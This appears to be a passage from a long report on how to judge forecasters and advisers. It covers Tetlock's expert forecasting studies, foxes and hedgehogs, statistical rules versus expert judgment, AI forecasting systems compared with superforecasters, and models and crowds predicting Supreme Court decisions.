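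Forecasts of nuclear war are harder to judge, because the people who give a rare disaster the lowest probability will have the best record until it happens. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score across their 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The same problem arises in judging advisers who forecast catastrophes caused by AI.

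For such events Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule:

Log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A lower log score is better, as with the Brier score. If a disaster happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a person who gave it 10% gets 0.81, a small difference. Their log scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the person who gave it 1% gets twice the penalty. But no one can use the log score to determine whether 1% or 10% was the right forecast in the years when nothing happened.

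Some forecasters predict dramatic changes so often that they catch a few that everyone else missed, but they also raise many false alarms. Gardner and Tetlock say that whether the hits justify the false alarms is a value judgment. Comparing Brier scores can't settle it, because the score penalizes a 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen exactly as much as a 10% forecast of something that does.

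Researchers can compare forecasters without deciding whether missed events or false alarms are worse. They pick a threshold, say 30%, and assume an official acts whenever a forecast reaches it. They then count how many events the official would have caught and how often the official would have acted for nothing, and repeat the count for every other threshold. Tetlock and colleagues did this for the long-range forecasts. On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast better at every threshold, so an official should have preferred them regardless of which error the official feared more. On borders, whether specialists did better sometimes depended on the threshold.

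If an official had acted whenever a specialist gave a country at least a 30% chance of going nuclear within five years, the official would have acted in 82% of the cases where the country did and only 4% of the cases where it didn't. But the 82% is based on 11 specialists' forecasts for one country. Pakistan was the only country on the list that went nuclear within five years of a forecast, and nine of the 11 specialists gave it at least a 30% chance.

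The same counts give an overall measure of discrimination, the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the others' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. All these scores are far above guessing, which Tetlock and colleagues attribute partly to easy questions and partly to unusually good forecasters.

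### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about such results. Radical Skeptics believe that small accidents keep changing the course of history, so long-range forecasting is futile and any success is luck. Moderate Meliorists believe that some subjects are predictable for a while, and that some people are better than others at predicting them. Each school can cite part of the results, because specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

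Each school can also explain away the evidence against it. Skeptics can call the nuclear result a fluke, and meliorists can blame the borders result on the hurried conditions, although the nuclear specialists were just as hurried. Some claims of success also depend on a weak baseline. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the nuclear specialists' errors and found that the specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after 100 years. But the "no change" rule also beat that forecast, at every horizon and on both subjects.

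The researchers propose that Skeptics and Meliorists design a study together and say beforehand what result would change their minds. For forecasts more than five years ahead, a Skeptic might predict that specialists will have an advantage of zero, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while a Meliorist might predict 0.2, give or take 0.15. The advantage on nuclear weapons was 0.4, which misses the Skeptic's prediction by four times its margin of error and the Meliorist's by only 1.3 times. The researchers made up these predictions when they already knew the result, so the predictions only illustrate the method. In a real test, each side would also choose some of the questions, because the choice of questions can strongly affect who wins.

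Tetlock and colleagues suggest an experiment for a new round of forecasts running from 2024 to 2049. Some non-specialists would get a short checklist of questions about each country, such as whether it has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If these non-specialists then forecast as well as the specialists, the specialists' advantage would consist of knowing which questions to ask. The researchers expect the checklist to help much less with forecasts about borders.

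## Foxes, hedgehogs and forecasting accuracy

In Tetlock's main study, knowing more about a subject made little difference to accuracy. Experts' style of reasoning mattered more, and Tetlock used it to divide them into foxes and hedgehogs.

### From Greek verse to a questionnaire

The labels come from the ancient Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that a fox knows many things but a hedgehog knows one big thing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin borrowed the line for an essay on Tolstoy's theory of history. LessWrong's *Cognitive style* explains that Berlin's hedgehogs view the world through a single defining idea, while his foxes draw on many kinds of experience.

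Tetlock turned Berlin's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs into a scale by asking experts to agree or disagree with 13 statements. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz*, a blog post, reproduces them with points based on Tetlock's weights. In the item with the most weight, people read a description of Berlin's distinction and say where they would place themselves. Experts scored closer to the fox end if they thought politics was inherently unpredictable, or could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. They scored closer to the hedgehog end if they disliked questions with many possible answers or made important decisions quickly and confidently. The scale mixes beliefs about politics with personal habits, so two people could get the same score for different reasons.

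### How far ahead the foxes were

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the book's results on a single index of accuracy, with the average expert at zero:

| Forecaster or rule | Accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of trends | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of trends | 0.025 |
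| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.000 |
| Equal odds (the "chimp") | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes led hedgehogs by 0.040 but trailed the formal models by 0.055. A government that relied on hedgehogs would have gained some accuracy by switching to foxes, and still more by then switching to the models. Even the best foxes' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 47% for the models and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs.

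*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify good forecasters, gives the correlation between Tetlock's scale and calibration as 0.35 in one place and 0.30 in another. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that the foxier of two experts chosen at random will be the better calibrated about 61% of the time. The scale is therefore useful, but many hedgehogs are also well calibrated.

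*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), reports that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts. They were also less accurate inside their own fields than outside them, while foxes were more accurate inside. These opposite effects may partly explain why specialists as a whole did no better than outsiders. Perhaps a hedgehog who knows more facts can build a stronger case for the same big idea. Gardner and Tetlock say that hedgehogs explaining a forecast were more likely to write "moreover" than "however" and tended to build momentum toward the conclusion they preferred.

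### Too many scenarios

Foxes can err by taking too many possibilities seriously. Tetlock had experts imagine in detail various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Consultants sell such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Caplan (Econlib, 2006) reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that afterwards the average expert gave Canada's possible futures a total of 158%, although only one of them could happen.

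The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that never took place. The exercise reduced accuracy most among foxes who specialized in the subject, presumably because they could imagine each scenario in convincing detail. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same.

In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes making a similar mistake when answering a series of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus about the chance of human extinction from different causes. The answers were on course to add up to more than 100%, so Kokotajlo lowered them all. Someone who had considered only one or two of the causes could not have caught the error this way.

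### Ideology, intelligence and open-mindedness

Being a fox does not depend on political views, and experts on the left and right forecast about equally well. Moderates did somewhat better than extremists, but Overcoming Bias reports that this difference was large only among hedgehogs. The sources conflict on optimism. The summary of Tetlock's talk reports no difference between optimists and pessimists, while the blog post mentions a weak link between accuracy and beliefs about human potential.

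Foxes don't seem to be cleverer than hedgehogs either. The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of its volunteers, who forecast 199 events over two years. The volunteers' positions on the fox–hedgehog scale were almost unrelated to their scores on four reasoning tests, with no correlation above 0.05.

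Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own beliefs and taking it seriously. Among the volunteers, its correlation with being foxlike was only 0.09, although Tetlock called it "close to this notion of being more foxlike" in the class that Edge published. Being foxlike had a stronger correlation (0.24) with scoring low on need for closure, which is the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity.

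That link is not surprising, since Tetlock's original questionnaire partly measured need for closure. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for volunteers, uses two of the questionnaire's 13 statements as examples of need for closure, including one about being annoyed by people who can't make up their minds. The project measured foxiness separately, with statements such as "I often step outside my preferred framework and look at events from other perspectives", so it did not exactly repeat the earlier test.

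### Later tests of the scale

In the Good Judgment Project, the scale barely predicted accuracy. The table shows how each measure correlated with forecasting accuracy in two studies of the project's volunteers. A positive number means that people who scored higher on that measure tended to forecast better.

| Quality | Mellers and colleagues | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
|---|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | 0.49 | 0.32 |
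| Making smaller updates | – | 0.45 |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 | – |
| Reasoning ability | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 and 0.20 (two tests) | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Being more of a fox | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Low need for closure | 0.03 | – |

With a correlation of 0.09, the foxier of two volunteers would be more accurate about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Mellers and colleagues reported a statistically significant correlation for open-minded thinking (0.10) but not for foxiness (0.09), though the two correlations are practically the same. The two studies also drew on the same project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

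A poor questionnaire explains part of the decline. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the reliability of the project's ten-item scale at 0.31, where 1 would mean the items measured one thing without error. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises it from 0.08 to about 0.14. The corrected correlation is still less than half of what Tetlock found among experts.

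The volunteers also differed from Tetlock's experts. They had chosen to join a contest that would score them, and they received regular feedback. Their questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, whereas Tetlock's hedgehogs had done worst on long-range questions. Most volunteers were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out mainly for their discrimination. If a fox's main advantage is being less overconfident, that advantage would matter less in such a group. Tetlock had also found the original correlation by searching through many characteristics of his experts, and the strongest result from a search like that often shrinks when someone tests it again.

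Researchers have largely replaced the scale with other measures. In the study by Mellers and colleagues, the number of times a person updated a forecast was the best predictor of accuracy. Part of this effect is automatic, because a person who revises a forecast as news arrives will be closer to the truth on more of the days that are scored. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the effect disappeared. Reasoning ability has been a more reliable predictor. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a later tournament, while open-minded thinking predicted it in one season of that tournament (0.15) but not in the next.

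### Defenses of hedgehogs

The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock in 2011, argued that Tetlock had tested hedgehogs on the wrong task. Forecasters can often predict what will happen next from past patterns without understanding the causes, but predicting the effect of a policy requires understanding them. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps to predict recessions, but a government could not prevent one by forcing the gap to change. Cochrane thinks a few firm principles, such as supply and demand, predict the effects of policies better than a mixture of perspectives. His main example is the economist Milton Friedman's 1968 argument that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down, which later events supported.

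This objection matters to anyone who advises on AI policy, because a warning that a bill will backfire is this kind of conditional forecast. But one famous success is weak evidence without a count of the hedgehogs whose principles led them to wrong forecasts. Cochrane also concedes that economists know the direction of a policy's effects much better than the size. An adviser who knows only that audits will slow companies down can't say whether the delay is worth accepting.

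The economist Robin Hanson answered that researchers can score conditional forecasts by using only those whose conditions came true. This would take a much bigger study. If one AI bill in eight passes, researchers would need about eight forecasts of the form "if this bill passes" for each one they could score. Gardner and Tetlock added that forecasters could always claim that the enacted policy wasn't quite the one they had meant.

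Gardner and Tetlock gave two further reasons for doubting Cochrane. Experts are no better at predicting changes of policy than at predicting other events, and their accuracy falls as they judge longer combinations of events. Neither reason fully answers his claim, because a person can know what a tariff would do without knowing whether a government will impose one, or how likely it is that the tariff will be imposed and have that effect. Gardner and Tetlock acknowledge that Cochrane's claim remains largely untested.

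Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs as useful to people who want to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting Japan's economy for a bank, and noticed that the bank's clients consulted several forecasters. As a rule of thumb, the two reviewers suggest asking four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, averaging the six forecasts, and using their spread as a measure of risk. This is roughly what the clients did. In Tetlock's data, the average hedgehog forecast was close to the average fox forecast, so consulting hedgehogs of both kinds should introduce little bias.

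This method depends heavily on the choice of hedgehogs. Suppose the foxes forecast growth of 1.5%, 2%, 2% and 2.5%, and the hedgehogs forecast −2% and 6%. The average is 2% with or without the hedgehogs, but they raise the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from about 0.4 to about 2.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the apparent risk comes from the two hedgehogs, who have a reason to stand out from the crowd whether or not the economy is unusually uncertain. If the client hears from the foxes and only the pessimistic hedgehog, the average falls to 1.2%. A legislator who takes advice on AI from a single hedgehog also depends on which hedgehog was chosen.

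Tschoegl and Armstrong have a better argument about dissent. They cite experiments in which people who sincerely disagreed with a group made others think harder about opposing views than people who were only playing devil's advocate. A hedgehog can therefore improve a discussion even when wrong. According to the summary of Tetlock's talk, some hedgehogs correctly predicted Yugoslavia's civil war and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but their many misses included predictions of a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations. Tetlock later came to value hedgehogs as a source of ideas. According to Kokotajlo, he thinks they do the deep work of building causal models and raising questions, which foxes can then combine into forecasts. If so, a government that consulted only foxes might eventually leave them with fewer ideas to use.

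### Whether thinking like a fox helps

These correlations don't show that acting like a fox makes people more accurate. Foxes may forecast better because of another trait, or people may grow more tentative after keeping track of their mistakes. Atanasov and Himmelstein say that their findings are more useful for choosing forecasters than for helping them improve.

Even for choosing advisers, the scale would work badly once people knew its purpose, because it relies on self-description and anyone who has heard of Tetlock's results knows which answers look good. The blogger who reproduced the questionnaire found it hard to answer without bias for this reason and, after trying to compensate, scored as a mild hedgehog. Advisers could just as easily learn to sound like foxes by saying "however" more often.

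To test whether a fox's habits improve accuracy, researchers would have to get some people to adopt them and compare their forecasts with those of similar people who did not. The scenario exercise partly did this by pushing experts to consider more possibilities than they otherwise would have, and it made the foxes' forecasts worse.

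## Statistical rules compared with expert judgment

Even the foxes in Tetlock's main study were less accurate than the formal statistical models. Psychologists had already seen simple formulas outperform trained professionals in their own field. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

### Clinical and actuarial prediction

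Meehl compared two ways of predicting an outcome from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In actuarial prediction, a fixed rule based on earlier cases produces the prediction, and nobody adjusts the result. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) draw the same distinction in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. The word "clinical" comes from medicine, but a lobbyist who reads a bill and estimates its chances of passing is also predicting clinically.

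Statistical rules and expert judgment can use the same information, including impressions. For example, a formula can combine an interviewer's rating of a candidate's confidence with exam results. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, use the broader term "mechanical" for any formal procedure, such as an equation.

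Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, on outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, although the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

By 2000 there were enough studies for a large meta-analysis. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behavior, and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had earlier sorted the studies by result:

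| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rule clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinicians clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

The share of studies favoring each method depends on how researchers measure accuracy and what they count as a tie. In the 2000 paper, rules were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. So rules don't always beat experts, and often only match them. A tie is still a reason to use the rule if it costs less than a professional's time.

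The clinicians' experience made no difference to the overall result, and they did worse relative to the statistical rules when the information included an interview. That should worry advisers who rely heavily on their impressions from meeting legislators. However, none of this evidence is about politics, and the studies could only cover tasks for which someone had built a rule.

### Why rules do better

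A formula gives each fact the same weight every time. An adviser might treat a hostile editorial as decisive for one bill and ignore a similar editorial about another a week later. The bills may differ in a way that justifies this, but often the adviser is being inconsistent.

A rule fitted to past cases also accounts for the base rate. If 12% of earlier bills passed, the rule's forecasts for those bills will average about 12%, and a bill gets a higher forecast only if it has features that were more common among the bills that passed. Meehl believed clinicians consistently neglected base rates when they discussed individual patients.

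Random variation in a person's judgments, or noise, reduces accuracy even if the person is right on average. Suppose a bill's real chance of passing is 12%, and an adviser says 2% on some days and 22% on others. Each forecast is off by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score and worsens it from about 0.106 to 0.116. A rule that always gives 12% avoids this added error.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much noise can matter. He gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic (broadly, whether the patient had lost touch with reality). He then fitted an equation for each clinician that predicted their judgments from the test's 11 scales. Although the equations contained no information about the correct diagnoses, they were almost always more accurate on new cases than the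 clinicians they were modeled on.

Kahneman and Klein think noise in the clinicians' judgments is the only plausible explanation for the equations' greater accuracy. Each equation kept the clinician's usual weights and removed everything else, including the clinician's inconsistency and any real insight into unusual combinations of symptoms. The insight must therefore have improved accuracy less than the inconsistency reduced it. Kahneman and Klein add that a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth found the same effect across many other studies.

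Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, found that even a rule's weights hardly needed to be accurate. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he put the cues on a common scale and added them up. The table shows the correlation between several methods' predictions and the outcomes in Goldberg's study and in a study of graduate students at the University of Oregon.

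| Method | Patients' diagnoses | Students' later ratings by faculty |
|---|---|---|
| The judges themselves | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Equations imitating the judges | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Weights fitted to outcomes, then tested on other cases | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in both studies. Fitted weights did better than equal weights with the 861 patients but worse with the 111 students. When a formula is fitted to few cases, its weights partly reflect chance features of those cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the Oregon admissions committee, because the study could include only admitted students and so gave the committee no credit for any weak applicants it turned away.

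Someone still has to choose the cues and know whether each makes the outcome more or less likely before a rule can add them up. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the cues. If the same is true in policy, an adviser's list of what to look for in a bill may be more useful than their overall judgment of it.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, so a sensible person would disregard its prediction.

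People often see exceptions to a statistical rule where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe researchers' attempts to help clinicians beat Goldberg's simple rule, which added three scales of a psychological test and subtracted two others. The rule classified 70% of the patients correctly, while the clinicians averaged 62% and the best of them got 67%. Some judges practiced on profiles with the correct answer on the back, making up to 4,000 judgments, but none reached 70%. In a further test, judges could see the rule's answer for each patient and decide whether to follow it. They improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following it.

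There is similar evidence from business. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

Overruling a good formula usually lowers accuracy because most of the predictions being reversed were correct. Suppose a rule correctly predicts the outcome of 80 out of 100 bills and an adviser reverses 20 of its predictions. If the adviser chooses those 20 no better than at random, we would expect 16 of them to have been correct. Reversing them loses those 16 and gains only four, so the total falls from 80 to 68. To break even, the adviser has to pick bills on which the rule is wrong half the time, two and a half times its usual error rate.

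Feeling sure of a judgment is weak evidence that it is accurate. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

A broken leg is easy to confirm and nearly settles the question. In state politics, a governor's firm promise to veto a bill comes close, as the fate of Maine's data center moratorium suggests. An adviser's sense that the mood in the capitol has changed is a much weaker reason to overrule a formula, even if it is sometimes right.

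### A rule for state AI bills

To build a rule for a policy question, an analyst needs many similar past cases, cues that different people would record the same way, and an outcome that everyone agrees on. Whether a state AI bill will pass is a question that meets these conditions fairly well. There are more than a thousand such bills a year, public records show their sponsors and which committees approved them, and people seldom dispute whether a bill became law.

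Writing a statistical rule to predict whether a law will backfire is much harder. Few AI laws have been in force for long, analysts might disagree about whether a definition is "too broad", and a company and a consumer group might disagree about whether the results were bad.

Here is an invented rule for passage. A bill gets one point for each of these:

- its sponsor belongs to the party that controls the chamber
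- a committee has approved it
- a matching bill is moving through the other chamber

Suppose an analyst scores 1,000 bills from past sessions, all at the same stage of the session, and counts how many became law:

| Points | Bills | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| 3 | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The rates in the last column become the forecasts for the next session's bills. If the pattern holds, the rule's Brier score will be about 0.080, compared with 0.106 for giving every bill a 12% chance. A small campaign group could safely ignore most of the 700 bills with no points or one point, since only 23 of them passed.

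The rule gives all 100 bills with three points a 55% chance of passing, so it is nearly useless for choosing among them. It scores 0.2475 on those bills, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for each. If an adviser who knows the sponsors can split the 100 into 50 bills that pass 80% of the time and 50 that pass 30% of the time, the score on those bills improves to 0.185, but the score on all 1,000 only improves from 0.080 to 0.074. So an adviser can give the campaign group what it needs and hardly improve the overall score.

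The rates can also go out of date. The share of state AI bills that passed fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025, and a federal ban on state AI laws would make the table useless at once. If governors often announce their vetoes early, the analyst should add these announcements as a fourth cue instead of relying on someone to remember them.

### AI forecasting systems

AI forecasting systems are a newer alternative to expert judgment. Most combine one or more language models with software that searches for news and past data and merges several forecasts into one. They can read the text of a bill or a news report, so nobody has to convert the relevant information into variables first.

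They also do some of what makes simple rules accurate. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that human forecasters often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed research. For one question, a system from the company Preseen interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. (De Neufville works with Preseen.)

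In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes. De Neufville had cautioned in August, when a bot was already leading, that such results were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

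Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. For a yes/no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the score is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26, which is roughly the score for giving a 60% chance to something that happens when the professionals gave it 60.2%. A year earlier the bots averaged −20.03, which is closer to the gap between 60% and 73%.

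The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance, though the teams may still have differed in skill. The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, the people who did best in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. But the superforecasters had answered different questions, in 2024, and the institute warns that its adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

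Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialized AI, on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. An ordinary human forecast averages 62.8. Harford's description of the index matches this formula:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

By that formula, a person who had given every state AI bill of 2025 a 12% chance would get about 67.5, nearly a superforecaster's score, without knowing anything about any particular bill. An AI system's score on one set of questions therefore can't be compared directly with an adviser's score on another.

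Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It says AI systems haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. This is a fair caveat to the results, since many of the effects policymakers care about take years to appear.

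For short-term questions with clear answers, such as whether a committee will approve a bill by June, the tie means that legislators can use an AI forecast as a cheap new baseline. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An adviser who disagrees with a good AI forecast on such a question should be able to name the "broken leg", the decisive fact that the system missed.

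The professionals at Metaculus were selected for forecasting well, while policy advisers usually get their jobs for other reasons. An AI system that ties with the professionals may therefore be more accurate than a typical adviser, but the tournament didn't test advisers. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has begun to collect evidence on political experts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares experts' forecasts of six political events with those of AI systems, but it doesn't yet report which were more accurate.

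The tie is also of little help in judging a warning that a bill will backfire, which is a conditional forecast. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters at these. De Neufville adds that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances, and a single probability leaves this out.

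Two equally accurate forecasters can also make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI did so within months. A 5% event will sometimes happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Advisers on AI governance therefore can't treat agreement between human and AI forecasters about the pace of AI as independent confirmation.

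## Insiders compared with models in predicting institutions

People close to an institution know things that a formula leaves out, such as how a judge reacted to a similar argument last year. To find out how much such knowledge helps, Ruger, Kim and two colleagues had legal specialists and a statistical model predict the same United States Supreme Court decisions, for cases argued in the term that began in October 2002. They report in *The supreme court forecasting project* that the model did better.

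### Legal experts and classification trees

The model was a set of classification trees. A tree asks a question about a case, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, explain that they fitted the trees to all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. The trees used six facts about each case:

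- which regional appeals court it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner (the side appealing), such as an employer
- the type of respondent (the other side)
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner raised the constitutionality of a law or practice

One tree first predicted whether the Court's decision would be unanimously liberal, and another predicted whether it would be unanimously conservative. If both trees or neither predicted a unanimous decision, nine more trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes determined the predicted outcome.

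The decision tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor shows how crude the model was. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse it. In 2003 the Court decided two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one on undergraduate admissions and one on law school admissions. The six facts the model used were the same for both cases, so the tree predicted a vote to reverse in each. It was right only about the undergraduate case. A lawyer who had read the briefs would have known that the two admissions systems worked differently.

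The 83 experts could use any information they liked, and each predicted only cases in their own field. Thirty-eight of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Predictions from both the experts and the model were due before oral argument.

| Correct predictions | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| Individual justices' votes | 66.7% | 67.9% |

The experts did slightly better than the model on votes but much worse on outcomes because they were least accurate about O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. If the other eight justices split four to four, a mistake about the ninth makes the predicted outcome wrong, but one mistaken vote in a 9–0 case does not.

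The experts also ignored information that was useful in the model. In surveys, large majorities rated three of the six facts it used as unimportant: the court a case came from and the identity of each side. The experts relied more on a few leading precedents, while the model weighted all 628 past cases equally.

The experts did better than the model on eight cases about judicial power, mostly narrow questions of procedure. One case was about whether a law's wording stopped a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would uphold the lower court 9–0. The model, whose decision trees could not take the law's wording into account, predicted a 5–4 reversal.

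The comparison covered only one term, which is a small sample. When Martin and colleagues counted only the experts' majority view on each case and left out ties, the experts were right about 66% of the time, and the gap between them and the model was small enough that it could have been chance. The researchers also had to correct the model's published forecasts because of a bug in their code.

Still, 59.1% is a poor result. The Court reverses most of the rulings it reviews, and *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) puts the historical accuracy of always guessing "reverse" at 62%. That rate varies by term, but the experts may well have done worse than this simple rule.

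The result mainly concerns law professors, since 71 of the experts were academics and only 12 were practicing appellate lawyers. Practitioners might do better, because they see how the justices question them and lose cases when they misjudge the Court. But if those 12 made an average number of forecasts, they made only about 25 in total, too few to detect anything but a very large advantage.

### Later court models and crowds

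The first model worked only for one group of nine justices. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) presents a model that could handle any period. It used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers tested it on 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each one. According to Illinois Tech's *Researchers Predict SCOTUS Decisions With Improved Accuracy*, the model was more than 70% accurate on votes and outcomes.

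Crowds did better still. In FantasySCOTUS, an online league started in 2009, people predict the Court's decisions. Its founder writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. With thousands of players, some of the best records must be partly due to luck.

The 2017 crowdsourcing study avoided part of this problem by choosing players only on their results in earlier cases. It combined forecasts from 7,284 people on 425 cases in 277,201 ways, some of which gave more weight to players with better records. The most accurate combinations got more than 80% right. The best of so many combinations will look more accurate than it is, which is a good reason to report the results for all of them, as the study does.

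The crowd had another advantage over the experts of 2002. Players could revise their forecasts until the Court ruled, so they could consider the justices' questions at oral argument. Some of the highest scorers revised often. The crowd's success is therefore only weak evidence that amateurs understand the Court better than professors do.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, says that human crowds had consistently beaten algorithms, and presents a model meant to change that. The model uses the same kind of neural network as language models and was trained on 15 years of text about the Court. In the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 82% of cases and 74% of votes correctly. Because a term has only about 65 cases, the 82% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the model is better than a good crowd.

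General-purpose language models are harder to assess. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the following term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated how well they did. For example, a model that mostly predicts "reverse" can get a misleadingly high accuracy score.

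### Intelligence analysts

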